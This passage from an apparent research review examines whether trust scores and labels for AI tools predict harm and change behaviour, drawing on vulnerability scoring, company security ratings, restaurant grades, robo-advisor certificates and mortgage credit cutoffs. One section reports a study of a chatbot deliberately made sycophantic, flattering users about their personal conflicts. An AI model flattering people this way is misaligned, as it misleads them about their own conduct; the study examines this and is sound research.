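EPSS specifies an event and a period, so anyone with records of attacks can test it. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compared scores from 1 December 2022 with attacks over the next 30 days, and the third version of EPSS did much better than CVSS or the two earlier versions. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version and about 0.025 for random guessing. Empirical Security helps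 build EPSS and sells support for it, so independent tests are also needed.

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) of the University of Milan tested whether scores for security flaws predict exploitation. They took the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% under each scoring system. They then counted how many of these flaws entered an official US catalog of exploited flaws within the next 180 days. The table also shows how many such flaws a random 5% would contain on average.

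| Flaws published | Number selected | Later in the catalog | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

EPSS clearly did better than CVSS on the 2025 flaws. So many flaws shared a CVSS score of 9.8 that the tie-breaking rule, which put the earliest published first, filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only 9 of the 40. For early 2026, CVSS could have caught 1 to 5 depending on how ties were broken, so neither score was clearly better. The test used the fourth version of EPSS, and the fifth may do better.

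EPSS still missed more than half of the 2025 flaws that entered the catalog, and fewer than 1% of the flaws it selected were among them. When an event is this rare, almost all the flaws a ranking selects are false alarms, even if it does eight times better than chance.

Scores can also change quickly. A week after publication, one flaw from December 2025 had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%. By day 30, its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. Its CVSS score had fallen to 8.8, too low to make the CVSS list, because Martinuz and Ceravolo's rules replaced the 9.9 with the government database's own rating. The flaw entered the catalog in March 2026.

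Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) are much more critical of EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They checked monthly EPSS scores for all 1,226 flaws then in the same catalog. Only 19.9% had reached a probability of 50% before being added to the catalog, and 22.4% had no score before then.

The missing scores are a weakness, but 50% is the wrong threshold for judging a probability. If 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 100 of them. All 100 would count as failures under that threshold, even though the score is perfectly calibrated. The first version of EPSS was fairly well calibrated, yet half of the flaws that attackers exploited had a probability of 5.7% or less. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* argues that only the whole set of predictions can show whether the probabilities are right. A security team could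 still fairly complain that a well-calibrated 5.7% gives little warning.

CVSS appears to do better in the same study. Among 600 Microsoft flaws, 12 of the 13 that attackers had exploited scored 7 or more. But more than half of all 600 scored that high, so a team that followed CVSS would have had hundreds of flaws to fix urgently.

The results also depend on what counts as exploitation. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, mentions evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month, almost ten times the number in the whole catalog that Koscinski and colleagues used. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all exploited flaws never appear in more than 0.02% of organisations. EPSS estimates the chance that a flaw will be used to attack someone somewhere, not the chance that it will be used against a particular company.

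EPSS also depends on companies that donate their attack data. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, warned that companies could stop donating data to an earlier version at any time and that outsiders could not see how that version's model was built. An AI trust score that relied on private incident data would have the same weakness.

### Company security ratings and later breaches

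Bitsight and SecurityScorecard rate the security of whole companies from evidence visible on the internet, such as outdated software and exposed services. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) describes how buyers and insurers use these ratings even though the firms keep their exact scoring methods secret. Like AI trust scores, these ratings combine many technical checks into one number. Researchers have compared the ratings with later incidents.

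The largest test is Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*. The insurance broker and consultancy took the Bitsight ratings of about 12,000 organisations at the start of each year from 2018 to 2021 and checked them against the cyber incidents those organisations reported to insurers during the year. Compared with organisations rated 750 or more, those rated 650 to 700 were 1.5 times as likely to have an incident, those rated 500 to 650 were 3.2 times as likely, and those rated below 500 were 4.8 times as likely.

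The ratings contain information about risk, but at least 88% of the worst-rated organisations reported no incident in a typical year. The average incident rate was 2.35% a year. The best-rated group had the lowest rate, so its rate was at most 2.35%, and the worst-rated group's rate was at most 4.8 times that, or about 11%.

Four components of Bitsight's rating predicted incidents better than the overall rating did. The best predictor was how quickly an organisation fixed known flaws in its systems. Marsh McLennan explains that these components had little weight in the overall rating, and that Bitsight planned to use the results when it revised its formula. An issuer with no outcome data can't make such a correction. PointGuard AI, for example, can't tell from its grades alone whether popularity should get 20% of the weight, or any weight at all.

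Bitsight supplied the ratings and had a stake in the result. Bitsight (2022) called the study independent and said Marsh McLennan chose the method, but didn't say who paid for it. The study also recommends that companies use Bitsight's measurements when negotiating insurance, so it is partly a sales document. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* describes a similar study that the company carried out with Marsh McLennan.

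An academic study with fewer commercial ties, Choi and Johnson's *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (2021), compared 257 American hospitals that had been breached with 331 similar hospitals that had not. Each extra point on Bitsight's scale was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, so a 100-point rise would correspond to about 45% lower odds (1 − 0.994^100). The study used only ratings from before each breach, because a breach can itself lower a hospital's rating. Bitsight provided the ratings but no funding, although Johnson had advised the company in its early years and still held options in it.

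The hospital study shows an association between ratings and breaches, but it can't be used to test calibration because Choi and Johnson deliberately included a large share of breached hospitals. The breach rate in their sample is therefore much higher than among hospitals in general. Bitsight's ratings also aren't probabilities, so a rating of 600 would be consistent with a breach rate of 1% or 20%, as long as hospitals with higher ratings had fewer breaches.

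### What would an AI trust score have to predict?

To test whether a trust score predicts harm, its issuer would first have to specify an event, a period and a unit. For example, a grade of B for an MCP server might mean that no more than two of every 1,000 companies that install it will lose private data through it within a year. "Safe" or "trustworthy" is too vague to test. The issuer would also need a record of such events, and each of the obvious sources has a serious gap.

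| Event | Possible record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The registry removes the artifact | Dated copies of the registry | Authors also delete harmless artifacts, and a bad score may itself cause the removal |
| Someone finds a serious flaw | Public databases of flaws | Popular artifacts attract more scrutiny |
| Attackers exploit the artifact | Attack sensors and official catalogs | Many attacks go unnoticed |
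| A user loses money or data | Insurance claims and breach notices | Small losses go unreported, and the cause may be unclear |

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked an AI trust score against later incidents. Some of these scores may still predict harm, just as Bitsight's ratings proved informative when tested. But nobody can yet say whether an artifact graded D causes harm more often than one graded A, or how much more often.

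Researchers have compared trust scores with other scores instead of with harm. Dutta and Moharir's two formulas, for instance, used the same descriptions of the agents. If those descriptions leave out whatever causes real incidents, the two formulas could agree perfectly and still fail to predict harm.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. The three benchmarks with the widest coverage ranked the same 18 models differently. The strongest correlation, 0.72, was between AgentHarm, which tests whether agents comply with harmful requests, and a separate jailbreak test. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is good evidence that they measure it consistently, but not that either predicts incidents.

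The same audit shows that results from a small sample of models can be misleading. Among the first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly on R-Judge, a test of whether models recognise unsafe behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. On R-Judge, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results, although it would have been useless as a judge.

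Evidence from real use gives some reason to doubt that trust scores predict harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how models behave in practice. It cites one study in which models that made many errors in use scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In another study, which covered more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

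### The same scanner in a different registry

Even an accurate scanner can produce misleading labels if the problem it looks for is rare. In the Monash audit of ClawHub, the scanner based on a language model flagged 61.06% of the skills that needed human review and correctly passed 81.28% of the others. Suppose that it performs equally well in a registry of 10,000 skills, of which 5% need review:

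- Of the 500 that need review, it flags about 305 and misses 195.
- Of the 9,500 that do not, it flags about 1,778 and passes 7,722.

The scanner flags about 2,083 skills, but only 305 of them (about 15%) need review. About 2.5% of the skills it passes also need review. A red label would therefore be wrong about six times out of seven, and a green label would lower the chance that a skill needs review only from 5% to 2.5%.

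| Share of all skills that need review | Share of flagged skills that do | Share of unflagged skills that do |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (the audited pool) | 67% | 23% |
| 5% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |

The scanner is the same in every row, so a registry cannot print the audit's 67% next to its own warnings. The static-analysis scanner does slightly better on flagged skills, since about 20% of them would need review if 5% of all skills did. But 4.1% of the skills it passed would also need review, so its green label would only slightly lower the chance that a skill needs review.

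These figures are rough because the audited pool was small. Recalculating the 15% with the limits of the audit's 95% intervals gives a range of about 10% to 22%. Malicious skills are a much narrower group than skills that need review. ClawHub judged about 0.3% of its skills malicious, so the last row is the closer match for them, but the audit did not measure how well the scanner detects malicious skills.

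The share of ClawHub skills that need review may be far above 5%. Xiong and Zhang report that the scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, about 37% of the 61,990 that all three scanners had checked. At the accuracy measured in the audit, the scanner would flag only 21% of skills if 5% needed review. For it to flag 37%, about 43% would have to need review. Either a large share of the registry needs review, or the scanner raises more false alarms outside the audited pool. Having people review a random sample of the whole registry could show which explanation is right.

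### Why AI incidents are harder to count than defaults

Serious AI incidents are rarer than loan defaults, which lenders eventually observe, and tests can miss them entirely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that what a clean result can establish depends on the harm rate and the number of tests. If each reply in a 520-prompt test has the same independent probability of being harmful, a model with a 1% harm rate would pass without a failure only about 0.5% of the time (0.99^520), so a clean result is strong evidence that the rate is lower. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass the same test 59% of the time, but would give about 1,000 harmful replies a day if people used it a million times daily.

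Rare incidents also make it hard to compare grades. Suppose that 0.1% of A-grade servers leak data in a year and 0.3% of D-grade servers do. With 1,000 servers in each group, an issuer would expect one leak among the As and three among the Ds, but the As would have at least as many leaks as the Ds almost a quarter of the time by chance. With 20,000 in each group, the expected numbers would be 20 and 60, and a reversal would be very unlikely, but that would take more servers than PointGuard AI graded in its whole survey.

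Artifacts also change before enough evidence builds up. A developer may replace a model before a year of incident data on it is available. On ClawHub, 63% of the skills listed in June 2026 dated from March and April, so a score fitted to February's skills would have applied mostly to newer ones by June. Xiong and Zhang recommend rechecking calibration after large shifts of this kind and recording the version of every model and threshold.

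The records needed to test a trust score can disappear. While Xiong and Zhang were working, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline and the registry stopped providing the text of users' comments. An issuer that wants to test its scores later would need to keep dated copies of the scores and the artifacts.

Acting on a score can also hide whether it was right. If a company blocks every agent with a D, those agents cannot harm it, and any incidents it does have will come from agents with better grades. Lenders have a similar problem because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. An issuer could partly address this by comparing companies that follow its scores with companies that ignore them, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

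Harm depends on how people deploy an artifact. To calculate a rate of harm, an issuer needs to know the number of incidents and how many people use the artifact, how often, and with what access. Ten leaks from a server with 100,000 installations suggest a much lower risk per installation than two leaks from a server with 50. Registries count downloads, but a download doesn't show whether anyone used the tool or what data it could reach.

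## How do people respond to grades, stars and AI trust labels?

A trust score can affect what people say they trust, what they choose, and how well they tell dependable artifacts from bad ones (appropriate reliance). It can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose 100 developers consider two MCP servers, one sound and one that leaks data, and 50 install each. The registry then puts the same "verified" badge on both, and installations rise to 70 each. The badge has changed the developers' choices, and they would probably say they trust the servers more. But 20 more of them now run the server that leaks, so appropriate reliance has not improved.

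Restaurants offer some of the best evidence on choices, because economists can compare the grade on display with what customers did next.

### Grades and stars on restaurants

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years without making them post the results. Within a month its supervisors voted to require posting, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card for its window. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. For lower scores, the card showed the number instead of a letter.

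In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie matched the inspections with confidential tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors arrived at random times, and some cities in the county required restaurants to display their cards months before other cities did, so at any given time some restaurants had cards and others didn't. This helped Jin and Leslie separate the effect of the cards from everything else that happened that year.

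Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so a 5.7% increase was nearly $15,000. Where display was voluntary, revenue at A-grade restaurants rose by 3.3%, and Jin and Leslie found no significant difference between an A and a B or C.

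Inspection scores also rose, by 4.4 points where displaying the grade was compulsory, after adjusting for two changes in the marking rules. The rise could reflect cleaner kitchens or inspectors' reluctance to give a B now that it cost the owner money. Jin and Leslie argued that kitchens had become cleaner, because hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by about 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California.

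*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) gives another likely cause for the fall in admissions. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by a single egg ranch, and it was dying down when grading began. Between 1997 and 1999 the reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in Los Angeles and by 46% in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had also introduced cards in 1998, they found much the same apparent effect.

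Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had still fallen markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, but that explanation would require the cards to have helped Orange County at least as much as Los Angeles. A further response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, adds two earlier years of data and reports no evidence that grading affected admissions.

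The dispute matters beyond Los Angeles because nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grading since the original study. Ho and colleagues found that people cited the study's illness figure in 61% of the debates they identified.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue or inspection scores, so there is still good evidence that diners responded to the cards. The evidence that kitchens became cleaner is now weaker, because the hospital records were the main reason to think that scores had not risen just because inspectors became more generous. A grade can therefore change where customers spend their money even if nobody knows whether it prevents harm.

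Yelp's star ratings allow a sharper test of how people choose, because the review site rounds each restaurant's average to the nearest half-star. Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, used this rounding to separate the effect of the stars from the quality of the restaurant. An average of 3.74 appears as 3.5 stars and an average of 3.76 as 4 stars, although the two restaurants are practically equal. If each had 100 reviews, one customer giving five stars instead of three would account for the difference.

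*Economists find Yelp significant to restaurants* (Yang, 2012) reports that, among 328 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area, moving from 3 to 3.5 stars raised the chance of selling out at peak times from 13% to 34%, and moving from 3.5 to 4 added another 19 percentage points. The diners' behavior was reasonable, because restaurants with 4 stars do have better reviews overall, and someone who sees only the stars cannot know when the averages behind two different ratings are just 0.02 apart.

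Stars mattered most when diners knew little else about a restaurant. Anderson and Magruder found no significant effect of stars for restaurants that popular guidebooks or newspaper rankings already covered. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, which also uses Yelp's rounding, reports that an extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%, but only at independent restaurants. Diners presumably knew what to expect from a chain.

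Where people see a rating also matters. San Francisco requires restaurants to post their hygiene scores on the premises, where customers may already have decided to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp showed the scores online, purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. They fell by a further 9% when Yelp added an alert to the pages of the worst ones. The alert used the same cutoff as the city's existing "poor" category, so much of its effect probably came from making the low scores more noticeable.

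### Do people read the number correctly?

Diners who prefer an A to a B are right, but they may misjudge how much worse a B is. In *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, Kim and Martin (2021) tested this with 1,149 people in California. Participants guessed how many of every 100 San Francisco restaurants with a given hygiene score had a high-risk violation, with a possible bonus for accuracy. They also said what they would pay for a meal at their usual restaurant if it had that score. The table shows the averages for the 379 people who received no extra information.

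| Hygiene score | Share with a high-risk violation | Average guess | Price people would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96–100 | 0% | 13% | $25.54 |
| 91–95 | 18% | 14% | $23.76 |
| 86–90 | 27% | 18% | $20.50 |
| 81–85 | 76% | 22% | $18.30 |
| 76–80 | 80% | 27% | $15.44 |
| 71–75 | 91% | 33% | $13.22 |

The guesses rise slowly and fairly evenly as the score falls, as if each point were worth about the same, but the true figures rise unevenly. Between the 86–90 band and the 81–85 band, the share of restaurants with a high-risk violation almost triples, while the average guess rose by only three percentage points and the price fell by $2.20. People were also too suspicious of the best restaurants, none of which had a high-risk violation.

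Inspectors deduct points for violations, so these figures measure how well people understood the score, not how well it predicts illness. Even on this easier test, people missed most of the danger at the lower end of the scale.

Participants also misjudged how San Francisco restaurants compared with each other. The average participant thought about 35% scored above 90, when 59% did, so a score of 88, which sounds good, was below the median.

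Kim and Martin showed a second group the actual distribution of scores, and a third group both the distribution and the city's explanation of each score range. The explanation had little effect on the worst misjudgement, which was about restaurants scoring 71 to 75. The average guess for these rose from 33% to 35%, when the true figure was 91%. For the best restaurants, the average guess moved further from the truth, from 13% to 16%. Kim and Martin estimate that people would have offered $2.87 less per meal, on average, if their beliefs had matched the facts. Each kind of extra information closed less than a third of that gap.

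A developer comparing two AI artifacts with scores of 88 and 83 could easily make the same mistake. Inspection records showed the jump in risk for restaurants, but most issuers of AI trust scores have published nothing comparable.

People can also assume that a label covers something it does not. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes an older study of a seal for online shops. The seal was meant to cover a shop's business and security practices, but it raised customers' expectations of the products instead. Users might likewise take Dominion Observatory's "trust score", which mostly measures reliability, as a guarantee of security.

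### What people say about AI labels

Studies conflict on whether labels for AI systems increase trust. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels increased the trust people expressed and their willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees also thought labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection. But Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust.

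The second study found one exception, which may explain part of the conflict. People who trusted the organisation that issued the seal also came to trust the AI system more. They may extend their trust in the issuer to the system, in which case a seal from an unknown body would add little. Wischnewski and colleagues also found that people most wanted seals certifying that someone had formally verified the system, but understood this kind least, so demand for a label is poor evidence that people know what it means.

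*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) discusses another possible explanation, the "trust tipping point". On this theory, a label helps a system that people find moderately trustworthy but does little for one they already trust or thoroughly distrust. Two studies could then get opposite results because they tested different systems.

Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 practitioners, most with hands-on experience of AI, about labels modelled on the EU's energy labels for appliances. The labels described properties of image-recognition models such as accuracy and energy use, but not safety. One software developer said the label "helps me to land on a decision immediately". Another compared it to shopping for a washing machine and called it consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". The interviewees' trust depended mostly on how usable the label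 was and how credible its issuer seemed. They disagreed about whether developers should be allowed to certify their own models.

This is the closest of these studies to a developer choosing a model, but it records what people said about a label, not what they chose using it. Five of the interviewees had worked with at least one of the researchers. A developer who decides immediately has probably not read the evidence behind the label, so a quick decision may not be a good one.

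Labels can reduce trust. In *Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment with 757 people, those who were more sceptical of a website's seal were more likely to suspect manipulation and to mistrust the provider. Developers who notice that the issuer of a trust score also sells security products might react the same way. Their suspicion could be useful if the score is unreliable, but it could also lead them to ignore a reliable one.

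The name of a score seems to matter less. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people a description of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked about systems that help drivers plan routes, park and steer. The wording made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI when something went wrong, how accountable they held it or how confident they would feel using it.

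People who read about "trustworthy" AI rated it as easier to use and more benevolent, but they did not report more general trust or a stronger intention to use it. Those two differences are weak evidence, because Dorsch and Deroy made 13 comparisons. If the wording had no effect and the comparisons were independent, two or more significant differences would appear by chance about one time in seven. Archestra's term "quality score" may therefore be more honest than "trust score" but may not change people's reactions much.

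### From stated trust to behaviour

People may say they value a certificate but pay little attention to it when they decide. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used a robo-advisor (a program that invests money for its clients) said certification was very important in choosing a financial adviser. In their own experiment, certification made almost no difference.

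In one study, 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an adviser should invest. One group was offered a robo-advisor with no information about quality checks. A second group was offered one with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars. A third group read that experts had formally verified the robo-advisor, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. The rest were offered a certified human adviser.

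| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-advisor, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-advisor, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-advisor, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three versions of the robo-advisor. The median investment was €15,000 higher with formal verification than with no information, and Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might influence behaviour without people noticing. But the mean was only about €4,300 higher, and individual investments varied so much that a rough 95% interval for this difference runs from €3,000 less to €12,000 more. The experiment therefore cannot show that people acted on a certificate they claimed to ignore, though it does not rule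 that out.

Participants who said they trusted their adviser more also invested more, with a correlation of 0.46, but the labels had no clear effect on either trust or investment. The money was imaginary, so participants had little reason to study the certificate as carefully as they might with their own savings.

Formal verification made people feel that they understood the robo-advisor better. On average, they rated their understanding 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 among people who had no information about quality checks. Tausch and colleagues did not test actual understanding, which may have been no better. A label that increases people's confidence without increasing their knowledge could make them worse at judging when to rely on a system.

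Investment results affected trust far more than any label did. Participants next learned that the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years, and the text attributed the result to both the adviser's strategy and the market. Average trust in the two groups then differed by 1.25 standard deviations. People who heard about a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.4 among those who heard about a loss. Five years of gains are some evidence of skill, but they don't reliably distinguish a sound adviser from a lucky one.

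Warnings may also change what people think of an AI system more than what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner where they read only that the chatbot was AI. A third group also read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth read the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

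The banner that mentioned only AI had no detectable effect. The next table compares the two stronger warnings with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
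| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Both warnings significantly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and how likely they were to use it again. Neither significantly changed people's belief that they were in the right or their intention to repair the relationship. The significant effects were small. A randomly chosen person who saw the flattery warning would trust the chatbot's morals less than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

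Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings shift perceptions without reliably reducing the chatbot's influence, but the contrast is less clear than their title suggests. The drop in people's belief that they were right (0.08 to 0.09) was almost as large as the drop in perceived objectivity (0.11), although only the drop in objectivity was statistically significant. The 95% intervals for the drop in belief include values of about 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The warnings may therefore have reduced the chatbot's influence slightly, but the study gives good reason to doubt that they reduced it much.

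Neither warning made people feel less understood or validated by the chatbot, which may be why its advice still influenced them. A warning on an MCP server could be more effective, since the user doesn't have to resist flattery and can decline to install the server. But the experiment is a reason not to treat lower trust reported in a questionnaire as proof that a warning protects anyone.

### Choosing a skill, a server or a model

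No one in these experiments saw a trust score while choosing an AI artifact from a registry, so any conclusion about skills, MCP servers or models is inferred from other markets and other kinds of label.

The restaurant studies suggest that scores will have the most influence on choices between artifacts by unknown authors. Most skills on ClawHub have no stars or comments, so a grade may be the only opinion a user sees. Buyers of a well-known model from OpenAI or Anthropic can also draw on their own experience, colleagues' opinions and many published tests. If the pattern holds for AI, scores will matter most where other information is least likely to reveal an issuer's mistake.

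A score is also more likely to affect a choice if it appears when the user is choosing. Skills.sh shows its audit results before installation, just as Yelp showed hygiene scores to people still deciding where to eat. A detailed report card on a separate website may influence fewer developers, even if it contains better evidence.

Once people start using an artifact, their experience with it could easily outweigh its grade, as the investment results outweighed the certificates. This is a particular problem for security. If a calendar tool books the right meetings for a month, its user knows that it is useful but not whether it copies the calendar to someone else. Kim and Martin expect people to learn what a rating means when they get repeated, clear feedback. Such feedback will often be missing, because a developer whose access key has leaked may never trace the leak to the tool that caused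 it.

The comparison with restaurants is weaker after the choice is made, because a developer can install a tool and still restrict what it can reach, while a diner can only eat the meal or go elsewhere. A good grade might lead the developer to grant more access than the tool needs. Companies may also have specialists who read the findings behind a grade, and some let software decide.

Registries could study some of this with data they already have. Anderson and Magruder's method would work on any scale that turns points into letters. Arcade, for example, could compare installations of servers that score 79 and get a B with installations of servers that score 80 and get an A. If the servers that scored 80 had many more installations, the letter would probably be the reason, unless their developers had made small changes just to reach 80.

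Testing whether people rely on trust scores appropriately would take an experiment. A registry could show volunteers harmless test skills, some of which request far more access than they need, and give each skill an accurate score, an inaccurate score or none. It could then record which skills people installed and what access they granted. A useful score would lead people to avoid the skills that request too much. The inaccurate scores would show how often people notice excessive requests when a skill has an undeserved A.

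## What happens when a score becomes a cutoff?

A developer who sees scores of 69 and 71 can treat the two tools as about equally risky, but a program that accepts any tool scoring at least 70 will install the second and refuse the first. It will also treat a 71 and a 99 alike. Letter grades jump at their boundaries too, but someone who sees a B still has to decide what to do about it, whereas the program applies its cutoff automatically.

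### Automatic gates

Anders's *Building a Trust Score MCP Server for Claude and Cursor* describes a function called trust_gate that an AI agent can call before it uses another agent or a software package. The function looks up a trust score out of 100, compares it with a threshold and returns "approve" or "reject". The threshold is 60 unless the user sets another. After a rejection, the agent looks for an alternative, so this can all happen without anyone seeing the score.

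AgentScore scans MCP packages, scores them from 0 to 100 and gives a verdict of allow, warn or block. Its Policy Gate repeats the check every time a developer proposes a change to a project's code, so a bad verdict on a package can stop the change from being merged. MCP Trust Registry publishes danger grades from A to F that an agent can look up before it connects to a server.

An automated check that uses only the grade ignores the explanation that comes with it. In MCP Trust Registry, a low grade can mean that a server discloses too little for anyone to verify that it is safe. A program that refuses every D treats that lack of information the same as evidence of danger. The registry also shows the age of each scan, and it stopped updating its grades in July 2026. A program that checked only the grade would keep accepting a server with an old A even if the server's code had changed since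 the scan.

A cutoff saves time largely because people skip checks they used to make. Economists have closely studied the consequences of skipping them in the American mortgage market.

### The mortgage cutoff at 620

In the mid-1990s, mortgage lenders began relying on FICO scores, which rank borrowers by their chance of missing payments. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, treated a score below 620 as a warning sign. Yet a borrower who scores 619 is almost exactly as risky as one who scores 621.

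Lenders often sold their loans to investors, who held them in large pools. This practice, called securitisation, moves most of the risk of default to the investors. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) argued in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with credit scores above 620, which gave lenders less reason to investigate those borrowers. Investors saw the credit score and the terms of the loan, but not what a lender could learn with more effort, such as how stable the borrower's income was likely to be.

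Keys and colleagues studied more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006 that had been sold to investors. They focused on "low-documentation" loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income. There were more than twice as many of these loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above the line should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted more often. The gap was roughly half a percentage point to one point, or 10% to 25% of the average default rate of about 5%.

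Interest rates, loan size relative to house price and average income in borrowers' neighbourhoods did not jump at 620, so they could not explain the extra defaults. Keys and colleagues also found no sign that borrowers had manipulated their scores to reach the cutoff. They concluded that lenders had screened borrowers above the cutoff less carefully.

Loans with full proof of income had a cutoff of 600. Again there were about twice as many loans just above the line as just below it, but defaults did not differ significantly. A lender that already has someone's payslips and bank statements has less to gain from further investigation, so skipping it does less damage.

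### Did lenders simply follow their own rule?

Bubb and Kaufman (2014, *Securitization and moral hazard*) agree that lenders looked less closely at borrowers above 620, but attribute this to rules written for the lenders themselves. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to do a basic review of borrowers above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then built the cutoffs into software that lenders used across the industry. If the software returned "approve", the lender usually did no further review. If it returned "refer", a person might ask for more documents or interview the borrower.

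The main dataset in the original study contained only loans that lenders had sold, so it could not show whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans above 620. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included loans that lenders had kept. In their main 2003–2007 sample, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2%, while the share of loans that lenders sold fell by 0.6 points. The cutoff also persisted in 2008 and 2009, when private investors had almost stopped buying mortgages.

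Bubb and Kaufman then applied the original method only to the loans that lenders had kept. Among these loans too, the number of loans jumped at 620, and the default rate jumped by 6.5 points. By the original reasoning, this would show that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

The two sides also disagree about the effects of laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey. Keys and colleagues argue that these laws briefly made loans harder to sell, and found that the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank by about 95% while the laws were in force. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and that the share of loans sold did not fall in either state.

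*Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), a later defence, examined both sold and kept loans and still found that securitisation affected screening for low-documentation loans to risky borrowers, through the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. Sales to investors may therefore have made lenders more careless in that part of the market. But these sales are unlikely to be the main cause of the cutoff, because the cutoff remained in use when private investors had almost disappeared.

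The two explanations imply different dangers for AI users. If Keys and colleagues are right, the risk is greatest when someone chooses tools on another's behalf. Suppose a client tells a contractor to use only plugins that score at least 70. The contractor gets paid whether or not a plugin causes a breach, and may not investigate a plugin further if it scores 70 or more. The client could make the contractor share the cost of a breach, or ask for evidence beyond the score.

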